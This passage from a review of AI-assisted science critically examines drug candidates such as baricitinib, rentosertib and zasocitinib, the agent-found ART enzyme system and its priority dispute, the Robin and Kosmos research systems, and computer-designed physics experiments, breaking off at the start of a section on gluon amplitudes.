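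They had searched the company's knowledge graph, a database of links between genes, diseases and drugs, some of which software had extracted from published papers. They wanted a drug that would stop the virus from entering lung cells. The search identified AAK1, an enzyme that helps cells take in particles from outside. Of 378 known AAK1 inhibitors, 47 were approved drugs, and six of those blocked AAK1 strongly. Some of the six were cancer drugs with serious side effects, but baricitinib, also among the six, was fairly well tolerated and reached a high enough concentration at its usual dose to block AAK1. As in Swanson's reasoning about fish oil, a middle term, here AAK1, linked the drug to the disease.

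Doctors already had a different reason to try such a drug. In January 2020, clinicians in Wuhan reported high levels of inflammatory proteins in severely ill patients, and hospitals were soon trying several drugs that suppress the immune system, including another Janus kinase inhibitor. Someone would probably have tried baricitinib without the search. The search identified it very early, when few people were considering it, and provided a second reason to expect it to work.

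Three large trials in hospital patients followed.

| Trial | Patients | Died within 28 days, with baricitinib | Died within 28 days, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | 12.4% | 13.6% |

In ACTT-2, patients on baricitinib recovered a day sooner, but the difference in deaths could have been chance. COV-BARRIER found a large difference in deaths but missed its main goal, which was to show that the drug kept patients from getting worse. RECOVERY is the most reliable because of its size. In that trial, baricitinib reduced the death rate by 13% (95% confidence interval 1% to 23%), or about one fewer death for every 80 patients treated. Nearly all of those patients were already taking steroids. US regulators gave the drug full approval for Covid-19 in May 2022.

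The trials support the hypothesis that baricitinib helps patients, but they do not show that it works by blocking AAK1, and that mechanism remains largely untested in patients. RECOVERY also found that dexamethasone and tocilizumab save lives, and both drugs calm the immune system but do not inhibit AAK1. Much of baricitinib's benefit may therefore come from calming the immune system, the effect doctors already had in mind.

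### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best-known drug whose developer credits AI with both finding the target and designing the molecule. Insilico developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills untreated patients within two to three years. *AI Meets IPF*, a company article on Springer Nature Communities, says the target and drug design were "discovered entirely using artificial intelligence", but the technical paper describes a larger role for people.

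#### How Insilico chose the target and the molecule

According to Ren and colleagues, a program called PandaOmics ranked possible targets using gene activity in patients' tissue, networks of interacting proteins, and text from papers, grant applications and clinical trials. The team limited the search to kinases, a large family of enzymes, and filtered for novel targets that a small molecule could reach. TNIK ranked first. Other researchers had linked it to several biological pathways that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a treatment target in this disease. TNIK's novelty is partly a result of the team's filtering for novel targets.

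A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to block TNIK. Cancer researchers had already made TNIK inhibitors, and crystal structures showed how two of them fit the enzyme. Insilico's team chose the pocket to aim for, specified a hydrogen bond with one particular amino acid and asked for molecules that would fill a cavity behind it. The first molecules bound TNIK strongly, but liver extracts broke them down quickly and they hardly dissolved. Further rounds of optimisation led to rentosertib. The work took about 18 months from target discovery to candidate. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, puts the cost at about $150,000 but warns that both figures are the industry's own.

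Of the kinases tested, rentosertib inhibited TNIK most strongly, with half its maximum effect at 31 nanomolar. At higher concentrations, still below one micromolar, it also inhibited other kinases that regulate scarring, including a receptor for TGF-β, one of the main signals behind fibrosis. Ren and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it may be one for patients, but it also means that a successful trial alone would not prove that TNIK was the right target.

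#### The phase 2a trial

After phase 1 trials in healthy people, Insilico tested rentosertib in 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving the drug. Three groups of 18 took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and 17 patients took a placebo. The trial mainly checked safety over 12 weeks, and rates of side effects were similar in all groups. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

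The result that made the news was a secondary outcome, the change in forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Doctors use this measure to follow the disease. The average change was +98.4 millilitres (mL) in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and −20.3 mL in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6).

The effect of the drug is the difference between the groups, which is 118.7 mL. One can estimate its interval from the half-widths of the two intervals, 87.5 and 95.9:

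√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 mL.

The true difference could therefore lie between about −11 and 249 mL. This range just includes zero, so the trial is encouraging but does not establish that the drug works. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three treatment groups, and the best of several noisy results tends to be larger than the true effect.

The trial was simply too small to settle the matter. The intervals imply that individual patients' changes varied with a standard deviation *σ* of about 180 mL. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ*, each group needs about

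*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *δ*²

patients. For a difference of 118.7 mL, that is 36 per group, twice as many as the trial had. A single bad measurement could also matter. One placebo patient's lung capacity differed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment. An error of that size shifts the average of 17 people by about 35 mL. Insilico also analysed the results without this patient and a similar one in the lowest-dose group.

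Some reviews make the result look stronger than it was. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* gives 98.4 mL as a significant improvement over placebo, but that figure is the change within the 60 mg group. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* notes that 98.4 mL exceeds the smallest change that matters to patients, about 80 mL. The average does exceed that threshold, but its confidence interval extends well below it.

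#### Similar results for other drugs

Other drugs for the same disease have had similar early results without any prominent claim about AI. HCPLive (2026) reports that GRI-0621 raised lung capacity by 99 mL compared with placebo in a phase 2a trial. Fierce Biotech's *Taking on pharma giants, Endeavor links IPF drug to improved lung function* describes a 12-week trial of ENV-101 in 41 patients, in which lung capacity rose by 1.9 percentage points on the drug and fell by 1.3 on placebo. Early results like these can fail to hold up in larger, longer trials, as happened with ziritaxestat. Its advantage over placebo was about 95 mL in a 12-week trial with 23 patients, but when Maher and colleagues followed patients for a year in two much larger trials, the drug did not slow the loss of lung capacity.

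Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who was not involved in the rentosertib trial, raises another doubt in Saintsing's *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*. Cruwys argues that Insilico used the same pathways, datasets and animal models as everyone else, and that this standard approach had not produced a new treatment in 14 years. That gap ended in October 2025, when US regulators approved nerandomilast. Cruwys is also troubled that rentosertib seemed to add nothing for patients already taking one of the two older drugs. Insilico says the same data show a similar trend with and without those drugs. Only about half the patients were taking them, so each comparison involves groups of roughly nine people, too few to show which interpretation is right.

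#### Standing in late 2026

Rentosertib is now in a phase 3 trial. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reports that 320 patients at 47 centres in China are due to take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main measure is how fast they lose lung capacity. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September, so even the first patient will not finish before September 2027.

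For comparison, Bristol Myers Squibb's phase 3 trial of admilparant in the same disease had about 1,255 patients. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lower dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity, but the higher dose's effect was not statistically significant with roughly 418 patients in each group, so a trial of 320 could easily miss a modest benefit.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib has the strongest clinical results so far, but its connection to AI is looser. It treats psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches of skin, by blocking TYK2, an enzyme that relays inflammatory signals. Researchers had already identified this target from genetic studies, and Bristol Myers Squibb has sold a TYK2 inhibitor, Sotyktu, since 2022.

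Nimbus Therapeutics, working with the software company Schrödinger, designed zasocitinib. In their 2023 paper on its discovery, Leit, Greenwood and colleagues credit a method called free-energy perturbation with an important part in finding the molecule's core. To compare two molecules, A and B, the software simulates the gradual change of A into B twice, once in the protein's pocket and once in water. The difference between the two energies,

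ΔΔ*G* = Δ*G*(pocket) − Δ*G*(water),

predicts how much more tightly B will bind, because the ratio of the dissociation constants is

*K*B / *K*A = e^(ΔΔ*G* / *RT*),

where *R* is the gas constant and *T* the temperature. At room temperature *RT* is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole, so a ΔΔ*G* of −1.4 means that B binds about ten times more tightly. Such calculations are often wrong by about 1 kilocalorie per mole, or a factor of five in binding. They are good enough to tell chemists which variants are not worth making, but chemists still had to decide what to aim for, make the promising variants and test them.

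The calculation used to design zasocitinib relies mainly on the physics of atoms, not on patterns learned from data. "Computer-aided" would therefore be a more accurate description than "AI-designed", although lists of AI-designed drugs often include it.

Takeda acquired zasocitinib in a $4 billion deal and took it through phase 3. Campbell (2026, *EADV 2026*) reports that, in a direct comparison, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu. That is one extra patient with clear skin for every four or five treated with zasocitinib instead of Sotyktu. Gardner (2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*) notes that zasocitinib had already beaten Otezla, another approved drug.

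Takeda's psoriasis drug is not yet on the market in the United States or Europe. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date of the US decision, after a priority review of data from nearly 3,000 patients. European regulators are also reviewing the drug.

Sotyktu's chemists also had computers, and Nimbus could learn from what Bristol Myers Squibb had published about the target, so the trial comparing zasocitinib with Sotyktu was not a simple test of computer design against human design. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026), Stein Gold, the lead investigator, attributes zasocitinib's better results to its greater selectivity for TYK2 and to how long it blocks interleukin-23, one of the signals that TYK2 relays. The designers were aiming for selectivity, but the duration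 of the effect also depends on the dose, which has little to do with how they found the molecule.

### Drugs that companies abandoned

Announcements of new candidates get more attention than later decisions to drop them. In January 2020, the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma announced that DSP-1181, intended for obsessive-compulsive disorder, would be the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Designing it had taken less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years, and had required only about 350 compounds.

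Sumitomo dropped DSP-1181 in 2022, saying that the phase 1 trial had not met its criteria. The company gave little detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether the problem was side effects, the way the body handled the drug or something else. A phase 1 trial does not test whether a drug works, so the result is not evidence about its effect on the disorder. DSP-1181 activated a known target, the serotonin receptor 5-HT1A, which the anxiety drug buspirone has acted on since the 1980s. The case supports the claim that software can speed up design, though a molecule designed quickly can still fail.

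REC-994 failed later, and its failure was more informative. The drug is tempol, an old compound that neutralizes reactive forms of oxygen. Researchers at the University of Utah, including a founder of the company Recursion, photographed human blood-vessel cells that lacked a gene linked to cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky vessels form in the brain. They used software to search about 2,100 known compounds for ones that made the cells look normal again. Tempol was one of the best, and it reduced the number of lesions in mice. The software's contribution was therefore a new use for an existing molecule, based on the appearance of cells rather than on a chosen target.

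Recursion then ran a phase 2 trial in 62 patients, who took a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for a year. In September 2024 it announced that the drug was safe and that brain scans showed a promising trend. Total lesion volume had shrunk in 8 of 16 patients on the high dose, compared with 5 of 18 on placebo. This difference of 22 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to 54, so chance could easily explain it. Patients did not clearly feel or function better. In May 2025 Recursion stopped the programme because longer follow-up had not confirmed the trend.

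Drugs commonly fail this way. A small trial meets its safety goal and one secondary measure looks good, but the good result disappears with more data. The phase 2a result for rentosertib is the same kind of evidence as the result for REC-994, though somewhat stronger because it uses a better-established measure of the disease.

BenevolentAI, which had successfully suggested baricitinib as a treatment within weeks of the Covid-19 outbreak, had a clearer failure in April 2023 with a drug of its own. The drug was BEN-2293, an eczema cream whose targets the company said its software had identified. In a phase 2a trial, the cream was safe but relieved neither itch nor inflammation better than a placebo.

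### Whether this is discovery or optimisation

Sceptics often object that most AI-designed molecules act on targets people had already found, so the software has only optimised. This is largely accurate. DSP-1181 and zasocitinib both act on proteins that older drugs already affect. TNIK, the target of rentosertib, is a partial exception at best. It was new as a treatment target for lung fibrosis, but cancer researchers had studied it for years, and *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* cites rentosertib as a success for a "well-characterized target".

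However, optimisation is also what most human drug designers do, and it can matter a great deal to patients. Zasocitinib and Sotyktu block the same enzyme, yet more than twice as many patients had clear skin on zasocitinib. Companies also have a good reason to prefer known targets. A drug works only if the target is right and the molecule is good, so its chance of success is roughly the product of the two probabilities. If a molecule has a 30% chance of being good enough, a drug for a proven target has about a 30% chance. For a new target that has only a one-in-five chance of being right, the chance falls to 6%. (These numbers are invented, but the penalty for a new target is real.)

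The objection also fails for some of the cases. The network that found halicin had no target and learned only which molecules stop bacteria from growing. The team worked out afterwards that halicin disrupts the flow of protons across the cell membrane. The software behind REC-994 likewise assessed cells by their appearance. These searches could in principle reveal biology nobody had suspected.

So far, though, the drugs that depended on less familiar biology have the weaker clinical record. Halicin has not been tested in humans, REC-994 failed, and rentosertib has no phase 3 result yet. Baricitinib succeeded, but possibly not for the reason the software suggested. The most successful new molecule, zasocitinib, acts on a target that people had chosen and another company had already validated.

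## Case reports of findings in biology by language-model agents

In most of the drug cases, people gave the software a fairly definite goal, such as finding a molecule that blocks a known enzyme. Researchers can also give language-model agents a large database and ask them to look for anything unusual. The best-known result of this kind is an enzyme system in phages (viruses that infect bacteria), which Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026. Within days, a biologist in Copenhagen replied that his team had known about it for years, and others objected that Anthropic had not yet discovered anything.

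### How the agents found ART

Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of what cells normally do, and bacteria often use them to defend against phages. The gene for a reverse transcriptase often sits next to the gene for a partner protein and a stretch of DNA that produces RNA that does not encode a protein. The DNA around these genes is therefore a sensible place to look for unfamiliar molecular systems.

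Biologists usually search for relatives of a known system with software that collects them and sorts them by features chosen in advance. In Anthropic's technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that such software misses anything unusual that those features don't capture. Surveys therefore usually end with an expert reading through the results, and experts cannot keep up with databases that double in size every four years. The team wanted to know whether agents could do some of this reading.

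*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search by agents running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The search started from a single brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task while a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, with no human input until it ended.

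| Stage of the search | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Protein clusters in the database | 1.9 billion |
| Reverse transcriptase clusters recovered | About 200,000 |
| Candidate families of partner proteins scored | 3,564 |
| Reports filed for people to read | 19 |

The main finding came from an agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase, not from the scoring step. The agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Anthropic named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART.

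Yoon and colleagues rely on the session transcripts as evidence that Claude recognised the repeats in the DNA itself. They also found signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. It is plausible that a language model could recognise repeats, because it learns by predicting text, and repetition makes the next letter easy to predict. But since the 1990s, biologists have had ordinary programs that find repeats. The agent probably contributed less by detecting the repeats than by judging that they were worth following up in this place.

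That judgement is still interesting because the agent noticed something that its assigned measure did not cover, whereas Cang's agents were weak at looking for anomalies. However, this was a single campaign, and nobody knows how many equally strange systems the agents passed over. Calculating a hit rate would also require knowing what became of the other 18 reports.

### What the experiments showed

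ART has three parts: the reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and an array of repeats. The array contains 3 to 21 copies of a unit about 200 letters long. The system occurs in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. Earlier studies had already identified the reverse transcriptase, but Anthropic claims novelty for the array and the partner gene.

Anthropic compares the layout of ART arrays to that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. A CRISPR array stores many different short sequences, mostly copied from viruses that attacked the cell's ancestors. The cell turns these sequences into guide RNAs, which proteins made from nearby *cas* genes use to find and cut matching DNA or RNA. ART arrays have no *cas* genes near them, so the resemblance is only in layout. It is a reason to test whether ART also uses RNA guides, but not evidence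 that it does.

People had a larger role after the search. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the technical report on this second phase: "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Human scientists did all the laboratory work.

Their tests showed that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Further evidence came from other researchers' published data on a *Staphylococcus* phage, in which the RNAs made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection. The RNAs probably have a function, since the phage makes so much of them, but their abundance doesn't show what it is.

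The most important gap is that nobody has shown that the reverse transcriptase copies the short RNAs, or any others, into DNA. Yoon and colleagues think these RNAs may direct the enzyme, but they do not know what the system does for the phage. Biologists could purify the enzyme and give it the RNAs to see whether it makes DNA, or delete the array from a phage and see whether infection changes. Both experiments are fairly standard, although jumbo phages can be hard to modify.

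In *Phage-triggered reverse transcription assembles a toxic repetitive gene from a non-coding RNA*, Wilkinson, Li and colleagues (2024) explained how another reverse transcriptase works as part of the bacterial defence system DRT2. The enzyme binds a neighbouring RNA and, when a phage infects the cell, copies part of it repeatedly, producing a string of DNA repeats. Together the repeats form a working gene, from which the cell makes a toxic protein that stops the infection from spreading. No one has yet established a comparable sequence of events for ART.

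### Who found ART first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, specialises in these enzymes. In *UG/Abi*, Mestre, Gao and colleagues had described a diverse family of bacterial reverse transcriptases that help cells defend themselves. He told the New York Times that he first came across the ART enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022. His team nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, but had not published them. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

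The team had also used Claude regularly to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account, and he told the New York Times he was concerned that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. He was more cautious with CNN in October, saying that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. He is still giving up Claude, and the headline of Martínez Ron's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (2026) quotes his advice that others look for alternatives.

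Anthropic denies the charge. In a statement that Bot Mutiny quotes, the company said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. It also said it knew of no published work describing ART. Mestre does not dispute the last point, since his team's work is unpublished.

Priority should be fairly easy to settle. Dated drafts and analysis files would show what Mestre's team knew and when, and independent biologists could compare them with Anthropic's report. If his account is right, his team already knew about ART, though no one had published it. Mestre would then be in much the same position as Scheele, who produced oxygen before Priestley but published later.

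It is harder to find out whether Claude had learned of the repeats from him, because Anthropic's training data is private. The session transcripts show an agent noticing repeats in raw DNA, but a model trained on a description of the system might behave the same way and give the same account of what it was doing. One test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's team noticed the repeats. Another would be to ask Mythos 5 what lies beside the enzyme's gene without showing it the sequence. A detailed correct answer would suggest that it had read about the system.

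Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". If he meant the repeats as well as the enzymes, the repeats are probably not hard to notice, and a capable agent reading the right stretch of DNA would have had little need of Mestre's notes. That would make contamination a less likely explanation, but it would also make the finding less impressive, because several specialists would already have noticed what Claude used a thousand agents to find.

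### Whether a pattern is a discovery

Other critics accept that the pattern is real but deny that finding it counts as a discovery. Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of the gene-editing company Mammoth Biosciences, argues that the discovery lies in working out the function. The chief executive of Eli Lilly endorsed a viral post with a similar argument, that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. MIT Technology Review concluded that the agents had helped with laboratory grunt work but had not made a discovery, according to a summary of its reporting in *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which also describes the post.

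The history of CRISPR gives this argument some support. Researchers in Osaka noticed its repeats in *E. coli* in 1987 but could not explain them. An experiment first showed in 2007 that bacteria use them to resist phages, and the editing tool followed in 2012. Most of the fame went to the people who did the later work, but that work could not have begun if nobody had noticed the repeats, and historians of CRISPR credit the Osaka group with that. In Kuhn's terms, Anthropic has recognised that something exists but not what it is, so it would be fair to call ART the start of a discovery.

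Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT who reviewed the report before its release, was more favourable and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". 张's *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that Feng Zhang also considers it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery. He did not say in either comment that the agents had completed a discovery.

Zhang's own laboratory had earlier found a repeat system in phages through a human-led project. It searched for relatives of CRISPR proteins and used a protein language model to group the results. One group stood out because regularly spaced repeats accompanied its genes, according to MIT's McGovern Institute. The group, called TIGR-Tas, contained more than 20,000 proteins, most of them from phages. The researchers then showed that the repeats encode RNA guides and that some of the proteins use these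 guides to cut chosen sites in DNA. Anthropic's agents reached the first stage, finding a repeat system, with much less human attention. Nobody has compared the time or cost of the two projects.

Judged by the five criteria, ART comes out unevenly.

| Criterion | Where ART stands |
| --- | --- |
| Novelty | Apparently new to the published record, but probably not to Mestre's team |
| Validity | Anyone can check the arrays in sequence data, and there is good evidence that phages make RNA from them |
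| Significance | Unknown, because a use depends on the function |
| Explanation | None yet |
| Machine contribution | Large in the search, smaller in the later analysis, none at the laboratory bench |

Anthropic's descriptions of Claude's contribution vary. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with an autonomous discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". It limits the scientists' part to the first prompt and the laboratory work, leaving out the later analysis they directed. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more accurate when he wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Even the first prompt contained a good deal of expertise, since people chose a family of enzymes that had already produced several useful tools. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas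 at Austin, pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

Press coverage tended to repeat the stronger version. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, called the work a major advance because the AI had made the discovery mostly on its own. It is reasonable to say that the AI carried out the 21.5-hour search mostly on its own, but whether the search was a discovery depends on whether one agrees with Harrington.

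Anthropic posted the report on the preprint server bioRxiv on 11 October. It revised its announcement on 28 October and still described the function as unknown.

### Robin and macular degeneration

An earlier system, Robin, started from a disease and proposed a treatment. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced it in May 2025.

The disease is dry age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys central vision. The retinal pigment epithelium is a layer of cells behind the eye's light-sensing cells. It engulfs and digests the worn-out tips that the light-sensing cells shed every day, a process called phagocytosis. In macular degeneration, this layer deteriorates.

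Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, call their approach "semi-autonomous", and the division of work supports that description.

| Step | Who did it |
| --- | --- |
| Choose the disease | People |
| Search the literature and propose a strategy and a laboratory test | Robin |
| Propose and rank drugs | Robin |
| Grow the cells and run the experiments | People |
| Analyse the measurements | Robin |
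| Propose the next experiment and more drugs | Robin |

Robin generated several possible strategies, and a language model ranked them by comparing them in pairs, much as Google's AI co-scientist does. Robin chose to increase phagocytosis. In the first round of tests, Y-27632 stood out. This laboratory chemical blocks Rho kinase, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin then suggested measuring which genes had become more active in the treated cells. One was *ABCA1*, which encodes a pump that removes fats from cells. In a second round, Robin proposed other drugs, including ripasudil, which also blocks Rho kinase and increased phagocytosis more than Y-27632 had. Doctors in Japan have prescribed ripasudil as eye drops for glaucoma since 2014.

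The experiments, all in cultured human cells, show that ripasudil makes the cells engulf more material, but not that this would slow the disease in a patient. Drugs that block Rho kinase also change how cells are shaped and how they move, so the increased uptake might be a side effect of a more general change. The evidence about *ABCA1* is weaker still. The gene became more active when phagocytosis increased, but showing that one caused the other would require blocking the gene and checking whether the effect disappeared. The team also did not compare Robin's choices with drugs picked by an eye specialist, so it is unknown whether Robin chose better than a person would.

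The main dispute is about prior art. Ghareeb and colleagues state that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. The wider idea was not new, though they may well be right about this one drug. In 2016, Croze and colleagues published experiments on how blocking Rho kinase affects human retinal pigment cells, explicitly with dry macular degeneration in mind. They studied how well the cells attached, multiplied and closed wounds, but not phagocytosis. Robin therefore combined a known class of drug with a disease for which others had already considered it, and gave a different reason to expect a benefit. A specialist could easily have thought of this, but it may still be worth testing in animals, particularly since ripasudil is already an approved drug.

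Robin's experiments were at least designed to test its hypothesis. ART may be more surprising, but it came with no definite hypothesis to test.

### How accurate Kosmos is

Robin and the ART search each produced many statements besides the one that made the news. Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released a later system, Kosmos, in November 2025. Kosmos is a useful case because its developers asked outside scientists to check a sample of its statements.

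A user gives Kosmos a dataset and a goal, and it works for up to 12 hours. Some of its agents analyse the data while others read papers, and all share a structured record of their findings. Mitchener and colleagues (2025) report that an average run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Each statement in the final report links to the code or paper that supports it, so a reader can check it without repeating the whole run.

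The reviewers examined 102 statements from three reports.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

A synthesis statement combines several results and interprets them. For example, the data might show that a protein is less common in older cells, and the literature might link that protein to cell death. The synthesis would be that losing the protein makes old cells vulnerable. This synthesis can be wrong even if both results are correct.

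With only 19 synthesis statements, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. It seems to be lower than the 84% average for the other two types. The gap is 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 50, but this interval was calculated as if the statements were independent, although they came from only three reports.

The overall accuracy of 79.4% depends on the mix of statements. If half of a report consisted of synthesis, the same rates would give an overall accuracy of about 71%. A discovery claim is usually a synthesis, so 58% is the better guide to how far to trust a finding from Kosmos. Errors can also accumulate. If a conclusion depends on four independent statements, each with an 85% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.85⁴, or 52%.

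Accurate findings may still be neither new nor significant. Mitchener and colleagues present seven findings as discoveries. Three match results that human researchers had already reached but had not published in a journal. Kosmos did not read those manuscripts while it was running, but some were available as preprints, so its language models may have seen them in training, which could explain at least some of the matches. The developers consider the other four findings new. One is genetic evidence that people with more of the enzyme SOD2 in their blood may develop less heart scarring. Experiments in mice had already suggested a similar link, and nobody has yet shown that raising SOD2 helps patients.

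Scientists who worked with Edison estimated that a single Kosmos run did the equivalent of about six months of their own research. None of them checked this estimate by doing the same project by hand, and it leaves out the time needed to find the one statement in five that is wrong. Edison acknowledges that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and its staff often run it several times on the same question.

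## Case reports in physics

AI systems in physics have produced designs for experiments, formulas and, most recently, a proposed theory of quantum gravity. Physicists can test a design by building it and a formula by comparing it with a direct calculation. A theory is much harder to check, because its mathematics can be correct even if the theory does not describe the world.

### Designs for experiments

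The longest-running work of this kind is by Mario Krenn, who began it as a student in Anton Zeilinger's group in Vienna. The group could not work out how to entangle three photons so that each had three possible values instead of the usual two, a state written |000⟩ + |111⟩ + |222⟩.

Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Search for New Quantum Experiments*, described a program called Melvin that found a way to produce an entangled three-photon state. Melvin combined standard optical parts, such as beam splitters and holograms, at random and calculated the resulting quantum state. If the state had the right kind of entanglement, the program removed unnecessary parts and reported the design. It also saved useful combinations as new parts, which made later searches faster. Erhard, Malik and colleagues produced the three-photon state in 2018 with a setup inspired by Melvin.

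#### An idea that people could reuse

Some of Melvin's designs were hard to understand. In one, the program had overlapped the paths of photons from different crystals, a trick that physicists had used in much simpler experiments in the early 1990s. Krenn and colleagues worked out why it helped and published the principle in 2017 as "entanglement by path identity".

A small example shows how it works. Certain crystals occasionally turn one laser photon into a pair. Suppose that four crystals send their pairs along paths *a* and *b*, *c* and *d*, *a* and *c*, and *b* and *d*. The paths overlap exactly, so nobody can tell which crystal a photon came from. If one photon arrives on each of the four paths, either the first two crystals fired or the last two did. If the first two make photons with the value 0 and the last two make photons with the value 1, the result is the entangled state

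(|0000⟩ + |1111⟩) / √2.

Krenn's group then drew such experiments as graphs, with a point for each path and a line for each crystal. Each way of pairing all the points along the lines adds one term to the state. Four points can be paired in only three ways, so this arrangement can have at most three terms. A physicist can use this rule without running Melvin, which is a good sign that people had understood the idea and not just copied a design.

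The graphs also made later programs faster. One of these programs, PyTheus, produced a design for entangling photons that had never interacted, without the entangled pairs and special joint measurement that the standard method requires. A team at Nanjing University built a version of the design and reported in 2024 that it worked.

#### Gravitational-wave detectors

In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025) applied a similar approach to much larger instruments. LIGO, the American observatory, splits a laser beam between two arms four kilometres long and measures the tiny differences in their length caused by a passing gravitational wave.

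The team's program, Urania, starts with a large grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters and adjusts settings such as how much light each mirror reflects. Setting a mirror's reflectivity to zero effectively removes it, so one grid contains an enormous number of possible detectors. Urania scores each design by its simulated noise over a chosen range of frequencies, within limits such as how much laser power the mirrors can withstand. The baseline was Voyager, a design by LIGO scientists for a future upgrade.

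The team published 50 designs that beat the baseline in simulation. The best would increase the volume of space in which a detector could observe events by up to 50 times. This is a smaller improvement in sensitivity than it sounds. A gravitational wave's amplitude falls in proportion to distance, so a detector with *g* times less noise can see *g* times as far and covers *g*³ times the volume. A 50-fold increase in volume therefore needs only

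*g* = 50^(1/3) ≈ 3.7.

Nobody has built any of these detectors, and each would be a very large project. The simulated gains hold only if the simulation includes every important source of noise, and keeping many connected mirrors aligned may be harder in practice.

The physicist Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that it took months to understand one of the program's designs. The program had added a three-kilometre-long ring in which light circulated before reaching the detector. The team concluded that the ring probably used a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had described decades earlier. Nobody had tried it, although thousands of people had worked on LIGO. Adhikari estimated that such ideas could have made LIGO 10% to 15% more sensitive all along, which would have increased the volume of space it could observe by a third to a half.

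### A formula for gluons

The best-known case involving a formula is a result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision from a scattering amplitude, which they usually find by adding up diagrams of every way the particles could interact. The number of diagrams grows extremely fast with the number of particles, but their sum is sometimes very simple.

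A gluon has plus or minus helicity, depending on whether it spins along or against its direction of motion. Physicists generally assumed that the tree-level amplitude (from diagrams without closed loops) was zero for more than three gluons if exactly one had minus helicity. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found an exception.

#### The loophole

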